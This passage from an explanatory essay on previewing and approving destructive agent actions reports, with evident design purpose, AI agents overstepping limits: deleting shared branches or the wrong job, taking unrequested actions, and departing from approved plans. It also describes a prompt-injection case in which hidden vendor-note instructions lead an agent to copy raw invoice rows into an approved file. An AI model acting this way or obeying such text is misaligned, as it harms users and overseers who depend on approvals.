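USING plan_customers AS p
WHERE p.plan_id = 731
  AND c.id = p.customer_id
  AND c.version = p.version
RETURNING c.id;
-- must return 1,900 rows

COMMIT;  -- or ROLLBACK if any check fails
```

The first command lets the plan run only once and only before it expires. If the owner double-clicks, or a program resends the click after a network fault, the executor does not run plan 731 again. Repeating this deletion would be harmless, but the same protection matters for a refund, where a repeat would cost money. The expiry time, perhaps fifteen minutes, limits how many changes can accumulate before the plan runs. It also keeps the owner from confirming a plan the next morning after forgetting what it was for.

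The executor has to check the row counts itself, because PostgreSQL doesn't treat a deletion of zero rows as an error. If any check fails, the software discards the plan and prepares a new preview.

Terraform users already work with stored plans. Terraform compares the setup described in a team's files with what exists at the cloud provider, then lists the changes needed to make them match. HashiCorp recommends saving this plan to a file, having a person review it, and applying that same file. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, the file contains Terraform's final decisions, so users can't add planning options when they apply it. Without a file, the command makes a new plan and asks for approval of it. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that an earlier plan made only for review may no longer match what the final plan will do.

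Terraform detects stale plans by checking a serial number that goes up each time it saves a new snapshot of its records. *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, explains that the number in the plan file must match the latest one. Once a team applies one plan, any others made from the same snapshot are invalid.

This is stricter than the shop's check, since a recorded change to one server blocks a plan for another. But it misses changes that people make directly at the cloud provider, because those don't raise the serial number. That is presumably one reason HashiCorp advises teams to prevent such changes. The shop's check would also miss a program's edits to customers if the program didn't raise their version numbers, so a database trigger should raise them.

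Terraform also treats any plan file passed to it as approved, and it cannot check whether a person has reviewed the file. An agent that can run both commands can therefore create and apply a plan without human review. To prevent this, a company has to keep the executor's password away from the agent and release it only for a plan that a person has confirmed.

### Tying the approval to the details

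The number 731 identifies a plan but doesn't protect its contents. A faulty program, or an agent with access to the plan store, could change the cutoff date after the owner had read the preview. A digest, which is a short string computed from a piece of data, makes such changes detectable. With a good method, changing even one character of the data produces a different string.

The software computes a digest of the whole plan, including the database name, the SQL, the customer numbers and versions, the counts and the expiry time. It attaches the digest to the confirmation button. Before running anything, the executor recomputes the stored plan's digest and stops if it differs from the one the owner confirmed.

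Two programs can write the same JSON record with different spacing or field order, which changes the digest. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a standard for online shopping by software agents, therefore requires a fixed format before signing. A digest also fails if an agent can replace both the plan and the confirmed digest. A digital signature prevents that, as long as the agent can't access the secret key that produces it.

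EU law already requires a similar link for remote electronic payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls it dynamic linking. When a customer approves a payment, the bank generates an authentication code for that amount and payee. Under the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, any change to either must invalidate the code, so it stops working if a criminal changes the payee after the customer has approved.

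The same rules require banks to protect the information displayed to the payer. A digest can't do this by itself. If a bug in the preview code hid the 8,400 orders, the digest would still match, and the executor would delete them.

The amount and payee are enough for a single payment because they are most of what the payer cares about. Bulk operations are harder to specify. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and to the payees, and someone who submitted a question to the European Banking Authority (EBA) was concerned that one file might contain thousands of account numbers. A digest can cover a list of any length, but the payer still has to check the list or trust it.

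The regulation also covers payments whose final amount isn't known yet: the customer approves a maximum. The shop could do the same, so that one customer's new order wouldn't stop the deletion of the others. The preview would show "up to 1,900 customers; anyone who orders before you confirm will stay", and the executor would skip customer 2087 and delete the rest. The preview would still be binding, because the owner would have confirmed that rule. This works when each row can be deleted independently, but not for a transfer between two accounts, where skipping one half would lose money.

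The EU is now replacing the payment law behind these rules. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on the new regulation on 29 October 2026. Most of the regulation will apply only 21 months after it enters into force, according to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*.

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, extends the link to purchases that an AI agent arranges. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant first signs a checkout, the record of what the agent wants to buy. The agent then prepares two documents, called mandates, each tied to that checkout by a digest. One authorizes the purchase and goes to the merchant, and the other authorizes the payment and goes to the companies that handle the money. The user sees and approves both on a "trusted surface", such as a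 screen in a payment app. Before completing the sale, the merchant checks that the digest matches its own checkout, and this check fails if the agent has switched checkouts since the user approved.

AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. It bans language models from the trusted surface and requires ordinary, predictable code for every verification, even when a company uses a model for other parts of the sale.

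AP2 also allows an agent to buy things while the user is away. The user signs a mandate that sets limits in advance, and the agent signs the final purchase with its own key. The protocol recommends giving the mandate the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish the task. It forbids the agent to present the mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, so the agent can't use one permission for several purchases. The merchant can check that the purchase falls within the limits, but the user doesn't see it beforehand and so has granted permission without inspecting a plan.

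### Effects outside the database

ROLLBACK can't undo effects outside the database. Suppose the shop's developer added a trigger that contacts a mailing company to remove a customer's address from its list whenever the shop deletes that customer. A dry run would set off the trigger 1,900 times. After the ROLLBACK, the customers would still be in the shop's database, but the mailing company would have removed them all from its list before the owner saw a preview.

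Kubernetes rejects dry runs, or previews of a change, that could have real effects. Before it stores a change, it can call programs known as admission controllers, which check or alter the request. If a dry run would call one that has side effects, the request fails. The design document for this feature, *KEP-576*, requires outside developers to declare that their controllers support dry runs. An error is much better than an accidental change, such as when a Prisma command meant only for planning erased a website's live database. But the protection depends on developers making accurate declarations.

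Other effects start only after a real change. When someone deletes a Kubernetes object, separate programs may clean up whatever belonged to it, at any time and in any order. A dry run never stores the deletion, so it doesn't start this cleanup and can't show what the cleanup would remove.

Some actions can't be fully tested in advance. Sending an email as a test would deliver it, and a payment provider's test mode can't establish whether a particular customer's bank will accept a refund tomorrow. For these actions, the preview can only show what the system is about to send, such as the full text, the attachments, the amount and every recipient. The software should fix these details before it generates the preview and include them in the digest. Otherwise, an email approved for four thousand people could go to a different group if the list changes before the executor runs.

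Developers can make more of these effects visible by delaying them. The shop's trigger can write each message to a table in the shop's own database instead of contacting the mailing company directly, and a separate program can send the messages after COMMIT. A dry run then creates 1,900 messages, counts them for the preview and removes them with ROLLBACK. Once the owner confirms the deletion, the messages go out within moments, and the shop cannot recall them.

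## Can people recognise a wrong plan?

Binding ensures that the shop's software deletes exactly what the owner confirmed, so if the owner confirms a plan with the wrong cutoff date, the software will delete the wrong customers. A preview prevents this only if the owner notices that the date is wrong.

Measuring how well people check plans requires both the share of wrong plans they approve and the share of right plans they reject. The first rate isn't enough by itself, because someone who rejects every plan approves no wrong ones but also gets no work done.

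### Checking a paraphrase

Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2023), in *Did You Mean...?*, measured both rates using requests to a digital assistant, such as moving a meeting to another date. One model translated each request into a short program and gave a confidence score. The researchers took 100 programs with low scores, 67 of which were wrong. A second model turned each program back into an English sentence. For each program, three crowd workers read the conversation, the request and this paraphrase, and judged whether the assistant had understood. The researchers used the majority judgement.

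The workers accepted 31 of the 33 right programs, but they also accepted 37 of the 67 wrong ones. The table compares this with three other ways of handling the same requests:

| What the system does | Wrong programs run | Right programs run |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every program | 67 | 33 |
| Runs only programs above a confidence threshold | 16 | 16 |
| Runs programs whose paraphrase people accept | 37 | 31 |
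| Translates each accepted paraphrase into a new program and runs that | 28 | 40 |

The confidence threshold stopped more wrong programs than the workers did, but it also blocked about half of the correct ones. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the workers were judging what somebody else had meant, so their error rate doesn't show how people would do with typical requests of their own.

Some of the errors were impossible to see, because different programs could produce equivalent paraphrases. The paraphrasing model had learned from programs paired with the sentences users typed, so it wrote similar sentences, which leave out details that a program has to settle. Suppose one program moves next week's budget meeting to Tuesday, and another moves every future budget meeting. "Move the budget meeting to Tuesday" describes both. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme note that the model could also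 describe a program incorrectly. A template would avoid such mistakes, but it would still have to mention the detail that differs between programs.

Translating the accepted paraphrases again reduced the number of wrong programs from 37 to 28. The researchers suggest that this can remove typos and other quirks from the original request. Retranslating is sensible for a calendar, but in the shop it would break binding unless the owner saw a new preview first.

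Offering a choice of paraphrases didn't help much either. In a separate test of 100 requests, workers chose from up to ten paraphrases or rewrote the request themselves. In the 93 cases where they chose a paraphrase, they fixed 5 of the model's 39 errors but replaced 4 of its 54 correct programs with wrong ones. Many of the bad choices were between sentences that looked like rewordings of each other. A list of alternatives has to make their differences clear, which is why the shop's preview shows how many customers each option would add.

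### Showing what the action would do

An accurate description of a harmful action can still look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

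Eighty volunteers each used one of four displays to judge 12 requests of this kind, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The simplest display was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. Another added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The log display also included the user's original instructions and a list of everything the agent had done, in order.

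The last display, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but combined the relevant ones into a statement above the buttons. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but not whether this broke the user's instructions.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
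|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts with a combined statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the benefit of combining those facts is uncertain. After adjusting for differences such as task length, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. Their 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Reviewers decided about five seconds faster with the statement. But when a violation depended on a chain of steps, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

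These rates can give a rough idea of what a preview might achieve for Brown's manager, where a one-shot system that picks the likeliest reading is wrong 40% of the time. If users approved wrong plans as often as the volunteers approved unsafe requests, a wrong change would go through in 22% of cases with the conventional prompt and about 10% with the combined statement. Users would also reject a right plan in 5 to 9% of cases, but they would usually only have to try again. The preview would be a substantial improvement, though 10% is still a lot for changes that nobody can reverse.

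The reviewers in the study had an easier job than the shop owner. Half of the requests were unsafe, so reviewers had reason to be suspicious, whereas most of an ordinary assistant's plans may be fine. The log and the combined statement also included the user's written restriction, so reviewers could compare the action with it, but the shop owner never wrote down "keep the orders". On the other hand, the reviewers were volunteers with nothing to lose, and the owner might read more carefully when the customers are real.

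The statements in the study were also correct. In a separate test, the software meant to produce them flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and was inconclusive on the other six. Hossain and colleagues say the next experiment should include deliberately wrong summaries. Wrong summaries matter for the shop too, because an owner who trusts the preview's count of orders has little reason to look for orders it left out.

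### When a plan looks reasonable

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is a study of 248 people who used an assistant built on GPT-3.5. For each of six everyday tasks, such as exchanging money or booking a flight, the assistant wrote a numbered plan and carried it out in a simulation. Three of the original plans were good and three were flawed. About half the participants could edit the plans, and all of them had to say whether they trusted each plan to produce the correct outcome.

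Depending on the task and group, 75 to 97% of participants judged the good plans correctly, but only 3 to 27% judged the flawed plans correctly. Some participants remarked on how good the plans looked, and one mostly left them alone because "they looked fine".

These figures somewhat understate how well people judged the plans, because the researchers counted trust in a flawed plan as a mistake even if the plan was likely to work. When nobody intervened, the flawed plan for paying a credit card bill produced the correct result 78% of the time, so trusting it was fairly reasonable.

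The currency task is a better test. The user wanted two exchanges, but the plan put both in one step, and the assistant could take only one action per step. Unless someone split the step, the assistant always skipped an exchange. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, only 11% and 20% of participants distrusted it.

Even this error was hard to see in the plan, because the text mentioned both exchanges. Participants had to remember from the tutorial how the assistant turned steps into actions. A preview of the actions would have shown one exchange where the user expected two. He and colleagues similarly suggest showing the predicted action beside each step.

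Letting people edit the plans raised the success rate in the currency task from zero to between 10 and 13%, but participants also damaged good plans. In a task about setting alarms, 89 to 95% of runs succeeded when people couldn't edit the plan, compared with 75 to 82% when they could. Participants edited free text and could add, delete or split steps. A date field gives people fewer ways to break a plan, though they can still pick the wrong date.

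People can also miss errors after an agent has finished if its process looks plausible. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that records its steps.

In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the 12 attempts, it couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Only three of the six people affected noticed. A summary of the steps can easily leave out an assumption like this estimate.

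In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A written explanation linked its claims to screenshots. A checklist gave the requirements for the answer, then the agent's assumptions, such as that the family wouldn't bring guests.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
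| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 92% |
| Explanation with linked evidence | 52% | 83% |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The participants' comments support the ranking, though. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, and several praised the list of assumptions. But the checklist took the longest to review, about nine minutes per answer, and some people had trouble matching it to what the agent had done.

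For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate overall. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than before. A designer who judges previews by users' confidence could therefore choose one that makes mistakes harder to correct.

### Does it help to read code?

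Programmers may seem better able to check a plan because they can read the exact command. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested a similar belief in *STL* about formal specifications, which are rules written in mathematical logic. They asked 62 people to read rules for robots playing capture the flag and decide whether every plan the rules allowed would win the game. Each person answered 30 questions with three possible answers each, and the rules appeared as formulas, indented English or decision trees.

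On average, participants got 45% of the questions right, although they earned more for correct answers. They tended to approve the rules, so they were usually right when the rules were sound and usually wrong when the rules allowed the robots to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they had found one winning plan, when they should have been looking for a losing one.

Participants with experience in formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. Participants preferred the indented English, which resembles the style Lowden and De Roeck chose for their paraphrases, but format made no detectable difference to accuracy.

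This task was harder than reviewing a deletion, because participants had to imagine every game the rules allowed. A dry run spares the owner that work by computing the one result that matters. The tendency to look for confirmation could still mislead an owner, who might recognize a few customers who left long ago, decide that the plan is right, and never look for someone who shouldn't be on the list.

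SQL is more familiar than formal logic, but *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) found that people who knew SQL still submitted many wrong queries. In the study, 20 analysts and graduate students were given 12 questions about three databases. Half wrote the SQL by hand, and the other half used an assistant based on GPT-4o that always showed its SQL and let them edit it before running it.

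People who used the assistant were about 31% faster per question than those who wrote their own queries, but they got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64%. With only ten people in each group, this gap in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The assistant also kept timing out for one participant, and without that person the assistant group's score rises to 50%. The study doesn't establish that the assistant made people less accurate, but it gives no sign that seeing the SQL was enough for them to catch the assistant's errors.

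Of the 65 wrong answers from the assistant's users, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned plausible results. One question asked how many authors were named Adam. Four of the ten users submitted a query that also matched the surname Adams, so they got 39 instead of 21, and nothing about 39 looks wrong. A few sample rows would have helped if they had included Douglas Adams, but five people named Adam would have made the query look right.

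Participants' remarks did not reliably show whether they had succeeded. Ipeirotis and Zheng had usable recordings from four of the assistant's users. On 23 tasks, these users said something positive, such as that the query looked right, but their answers to 10 of those tasks were wrong. Participants received a fixed fee, so they had less reason to check carefully than someone about to delete company records.

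Active checking can fail in the same way. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people overseeing AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the results but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied considerably. A person who doesn't suspect a particular mistake is unlikely to test for it, so the shop's preview automatically shows examples from both sides of the cutoff date.

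### Discovering a choice

The most encouraging results come from showing people interpretations of their request that they hadn't considered. The system in *PleaSQLarify* generates about 50 possible SQL queries for a request and groups those with similar results. It then asks the user to accept or reject the parts of a query that best separate the groups, while showing how each choice affects the result.

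Twelve people who knew some SQL explored alternative interpretations of five ambiguous requests about a small film database. Four said they hadn't noticed that a request was ambiguous until they saw the alternatives. One request asked for films "lasting 2 hours", and a participant realized only while exploring the options that this could mean exactly two hours or at least two hours. Five found a query they considered more useful than the one they had intended.

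This suggests that a preview can help an owner who hasn't decided what to do about the 700 people who never ordered. But it may also lead people away from what they first wanted. Seven of the 12 participants failed at least once to find the query they had started with, although they could settle on another they liked. One felt they were "validating more, rather than being in control". Settling on a different query is harmless when exploring a film database, but an owner choosing between deletions needs an easy way to reject all the options and describe another.

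The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these discoveries people would have made with an ordinary assistant. Participants also had to understand pieces of SQL, and the system could offer only queries from its initial set. Still, the discovery that "2 hours" has two meanings is direct evidence that people can notice an ambiguity when the screen shows it.

Siu and colleagues also recommend giving people several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that people compare the options instead of looking for reasons to approve one. They suggest adding examples of what each specification would do. The crowd workers who chose badly between similar paraphrases saw only the sentences and the model's confidence scores. Showing the effects of each choice beside it might have helped them, though this needs testing.

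### Which form suits which reader?

People who don't know SQL need a preview that describes the effects using records they recognize. The shop's owner needs to see the number of customers and orders affected, what "the last year" means, and examples that could reveal a mistake. A fluent paraphrase is easier to read, but the crowd workers' results show how easily people can miss an error in one.

Explanations seem to work better when people can connect them to the query and act on them. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe a 30-person study of SQLucid, which links plain-language explanations to the matching parts of the SQL and lets users edit them. People completed 85% of tasks correctly with SQLucid, compared with 67% and 56% for two older tools, and the gap between novices and experts narrowed. They also describe a study by Ning and colleagues in which step-by-step explanations, diagrams and a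 dialogue gave no significant overall advantage over editing the SQL directly, though non-experts found the step-by-step explanations more useful.

People who know SQL should be able to open the exact command, because they may spot a wrong condition that a form doesn't show. But they also need to see the computed effects and the awkward cases, because someone who can read a pattern that matches "Adam" may still not realise that it also matches Douglas Adams.

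For someone supervising a long task, the original instructions, the agent's assumptions and the combined effect of its actions are more useful as the main display than a list of its steps. The full log should still be available for anyone who wants to check them. If the danger depends on several steps, the preview may also need to show how each step leads to the next.

None of these experiments tested people on a preview like the shop's, with computed effects and alternatives for deleting their own data. A fair test would mix wrong plans in among many right ones and measure how often people stop each kind. The existing results suggest that whether the owner notices a mistake would depend on what it is. An owner who expects to shorten a mailing list has a good chance of noticing "8,400 orders" on the delete button. But a cutoff of 6 December looks as reasonable as 1 January, so the owner may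 well miss that mistake unless the preview shows the two dates side by side.

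## When should the system stop and ask?

An owner who sees one preview a month will probably read it. If the assistant also asked before correcting a phone number, resending a receipt or renaming a product, the deletion of 1,900 customers might be the sixtieth action the owner approved that day. People pay less attention when they have to approve too often, which is called *approval fatigue*. A needless prompt therefore makes the owner less likely to read the next one, in addition to wasting a few seconds.

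### How people treat frequent prompts

Programmers who use coding agents see more permission requests than almost anyone. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about these requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approvals cancelled out the tool's speed, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

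About 77% of respondents said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges than at other prompts. This is self-reported, though, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Users could read every prompt and still approve 97%, because most commands are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use of its coding agent, in which 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted the user and an automated reviewer rejected seven of those 720. If the reviewer was right, a perfectly attentive person would also have approved 99% of the 720.

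Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. The testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may also have clicked fastest from the start, so fatigue may explain only part of the drop. But even the 17% is poor, because it means bare command prompts caught few dangerous actions before anyone had time to get tired.

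### Cutting prompts doesn't restore attention by itself

Users could avoid repeated prompts by setting rules in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them.

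One group approved or refused every action. Another saw only the actions that an automated reviewer forwarded to it. A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 60% |
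| An automated reviewer, which refers some actions to the user | 10.0 | 54% |
| The user's standing rules | 10.9 | 40% |

People with standing rules saw fewer prompts, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them during the day. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% for people without rules, who judged everything. One of these actions permanently deleted an old work timesheet. Among those who saw that prompt, 17 of 29 people with rules approved it, compared with 12 of 34 without rules.

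Yan's design can't explain the difference. People who had written a rule may have felt they had already dealt with the risk, but the comparison also excludes anyone who chose "never". A day of 18 actions is probably too short for much fatigue to build up, so the experiment doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures. It does show that a designer can nearly halve the number of prompts and end up with less protection.

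### Asking too little and asking too much

Agents can also fail to ask when they should. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had handled a task, and found 6,623. In 276 of them, the agent had taken a consequential step without asking, and in 81 it had asked needlessly.

Failure reports on Reddit don't show that agents ask too rarely. Someone who loses a week's work is much more likely to post about it than someone who had to click an extra button, and Mittal and colleagues say that their counts don't measure how common each failure is. When they described the failures to 73 experienced users, the share who had experienced each one was unrelated to its Reddit count.

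The same users rated needless questions among the least serious failures, with an average of 1.9 on a five-point scale. They considered acting without permission more serious and harder to notice. Designers should therefore weigh the two mistakes by how serious they are instead of trying to make them equally rare.

### What a prompt is worth

A rule for when to stop and ask has existed since 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming emails and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule one, then compared the expected utility of doing nothing, asking, and going ahead. Expected utility is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

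Going ahead is the best choice if the user wants the appointment and the worst if they don't, while asking is a compromise in both cases. LookOut therefore had two thresholds for the probability that the user wanted the appointment. It did nothing below the lower one, went ahead above the higher one, and asked in between. The thresholds can change with the circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so the program should require a higher probability before opening one.

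The same reasoning works for a destructive action, with an allowance for users who misjudge the preview. It needs six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the plan is wrong
- *d*, the share of wrong plans that the reader catches
- *L*, the loss if a wrong plan runs
- *c*, the cost of reading the preview
- *f*, the share of right plans that the reader rejects
- *r*, the cost of each such rejection

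Without a preview, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the user always pays *c*. A wrong plan still gets through with probability *p*(1 − *d*), and the user rejects a right plan with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. The expected cost is then

c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fr.

Asking is worthwhile when this is less than *pL*, which simplifies to

**p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × r.**

The left side is the loss that the preview prevents, and the right side is the reading time and mistaken rejections it causes. The formula leaves out the work of fixing a wrong plan after the user stops it, because the user would have had to redo the task anyway.

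Suppose 5% of the shop assistant's plans are wrong and the owner catches 60% of those. Reading a preview takes one minute. The owner also rejects 10% of correct plans, wasting ten minutes each time. The catch and rejection rates are within the range that Hossain and colleagues measured with their four displays. The right side comes to 1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 1.95 minutes.

If the owner needs 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, to rebuild the lost orders from payment records, a preview saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 2,000 = 60 minutes. That is about thirty times as long as the preview takes. If the assistant is renaming a product and a wrong name takes five minutes to fix, the preview saves an average of 0.15 minutes and isn't worth showing. A preview saves as much time as it takes when the mistake would take 65 minutes to fix.

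### When fewer prompts prevent more loss

The calculation treats *d* as fixed, but Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. For example, an assistant might carry out 100 actions in a day, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. Ten of them could each waste 2,000 minutes if wrong, and the other ninety could each waste five. In this example, the user catches 17% of wrong plans in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, and the ten serious actions are spread evenly through the day.

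| When the assistant asks | Prompts | Expected loss prevented | Cost of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before all 100 actions | 100 | 112 minutes | 195 minutes |
| Before the ten serious actions | 10 | 170 minutes | 20 minutes |

The assistant prevents 50% more loss with a tenth of the prompts. Asking about everything takes more of the user's time than it saves.

This result depends on the user's attention recovering when prompts become rarer, and Yan's experiment is a reason to doubt that it always does. But even if it didn't recover at all, and the user caught 11% of wrong plans either way, ten prompts would prevent 110 minutes of loss instead of 112 and save the user almost three hours of reading and mistaken rejections.

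Each prompt therefore makes later prompts less effective. If the fall from 17% to 5% happens evenly over 50 prompts, each one lowers the catch rate by 0.24 percentage points. The expected loss from the ten serious actions totals 1,000 minutes, so one extra prompt before them adds 2.4 minutes of expected loss. A prompt about a product name would prevent about three seconds of loss.

### Where the probability comes from

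A designer can estimate *p* from the model's stated confidence in its own plan, but that confidence doesn't account for interpretations the model missed. If the user meant "since 1 January" by "the last year" and the model missed that interpretation, it may report 99% confidence in the wrong date.

More information can make this worse. In one test, Li and colleagues gave the model everything about the database at the start instead of letting it look things up. It asked the user slightly fewer questions, 2.0 per task instead of 2.3, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 70%. They suggest the extra evidence made the model more confident that it could answer, although nothing in the database could show what the user meant.

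Yan found a similar weakness in a model that sorted tools by what they do, such as deleting or spending. If a user had banned a whole category, the model's errors would have let through 14% of the tools in it. Sending every low-confidence label to the user only reduced this to 11%, because most of the model's wrong labels were high-confidence.

Past approvals aren't a reliable guide either. Suppose users reject 3% of plans and never reject a right one. If they catch every wrong plan, 3% of plans are wrong. If they catch only 15% of the wrong plans, then 20% of plans are wrong, but the log looks the same. Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a preference, since they may reflect habit or a deadline. To find out whether users are missing wrong plans, a company could have someone carefully check a random sample of completed actions.

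Some signs that the system should ask are in the request itself and don't depend on the model's confidence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project). The agent deleted branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user typed "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. In both cases the agent filled in a target that the user hadn't specified. Ordinary software can check for this by comparing the command with the request. For instance, it could detect that the date 6 December 2025 isn't in the shop owner's sentence.

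For the most serious actions, a rough value of *p* is enough. Rearranging the rule gives the lowest chance of error at which asking pays:

p > (c + fr) / (dL + fr).

With the same values as before, the threshold falls quickly as the possible loss grows:

| Loss if the plan is wrong | Ask if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% |
| 65 minutes | 5% |
| 200 minutes | 1.7% |
| 2,000 minutes | 0.17% |

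An assistant would have to be right more than 998 times in 1,000 to reasonably skip the preview for the largest loss. Hardly anyone could establish that for requests in ordinary language, so the system should ask. When a mistake would take five minutes to fix, the system should proceed without asking unless the plan is more likely wrong than right. A good estimate of *p* matters mainly for losses between these two.

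### Sorting actions by what they could cost

Whether the system should ask depends mostly on the possible loss, so a designer can sort actions into a few risk tiers instead of calculating a probability each time. Many products offer few intermediate options. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely see or control.

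Anthropic sorts actions into tiers in Claude Code's automatic mode. The agent can read files freely and edit files inside the user's project, where version control keeps the earlier text. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer go to an automated reviewer. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

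Blocking is underused. If the answer to a prompt should always be no, the prompt only gives the user a chance to say yes by mistake. In Yan's experiment, none of the assistant's tasks required private information, so a "never" rule would have stopped both attempts to read it without interfering with the tasks. Only 10 of 35 people chose that rule, while 23 chose "ask". They couldn't know in advance what would come up, but a developer who knows what an assistant is for often can.

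For the shop, the tiers might look like this:

| Example | Cost of a mistake | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Count the customers in France | Almost none | Answers |
| Correct one phone number, keeping the old one on file | A few minutes | Makes the change and reports it |
| Mark 1,900 customers inactive | An hour or two | Shows the number and asks |
| Delete 1,900 customers and 8,400 orders | Days | Shows the full preview and asks |
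| Erase the whole customer table | Possibly the business | Refuses |

The software should choose the tier after the dry run, because you can't tell much about the damage from a command's name. It also has to add up related actions. Otherwise an agent could delete 1,900 customers one at a time without triggering a preview.

Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners care a great deal about whether they can reverse an action. Under the rule, *L* is small when an action is easy to reverse, so the prompt may not be worth showing.

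### One approval for a whole plan

Some requests involve several actions. The owner might ask the assistant to export the year's orders for the accountant, merge duplicate accounts, delete old customers and email the remaining ones. The assistant could ask for approval before each step, or show all four steps and ask once.

Approving a whole plan once means fewer interruptions than approving each command, and people may also judge a plan more critically than a single command. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. This comparison is weak evidence, because a user who rejects a plan may just want to improve it, and plans probably contain more to disagree with than routine commands do. Still, users can compare a plan with their goal, which is hard to do with one command out of forty.

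An agent may still do something else after the user approves its plan. Among the complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected, 763 concerned agents that departed from the expected course of a task, in some cases from a plan the user had approved. Approval should therefore bind the agent to every step of the plan, so that anything it adds needs a new preview.

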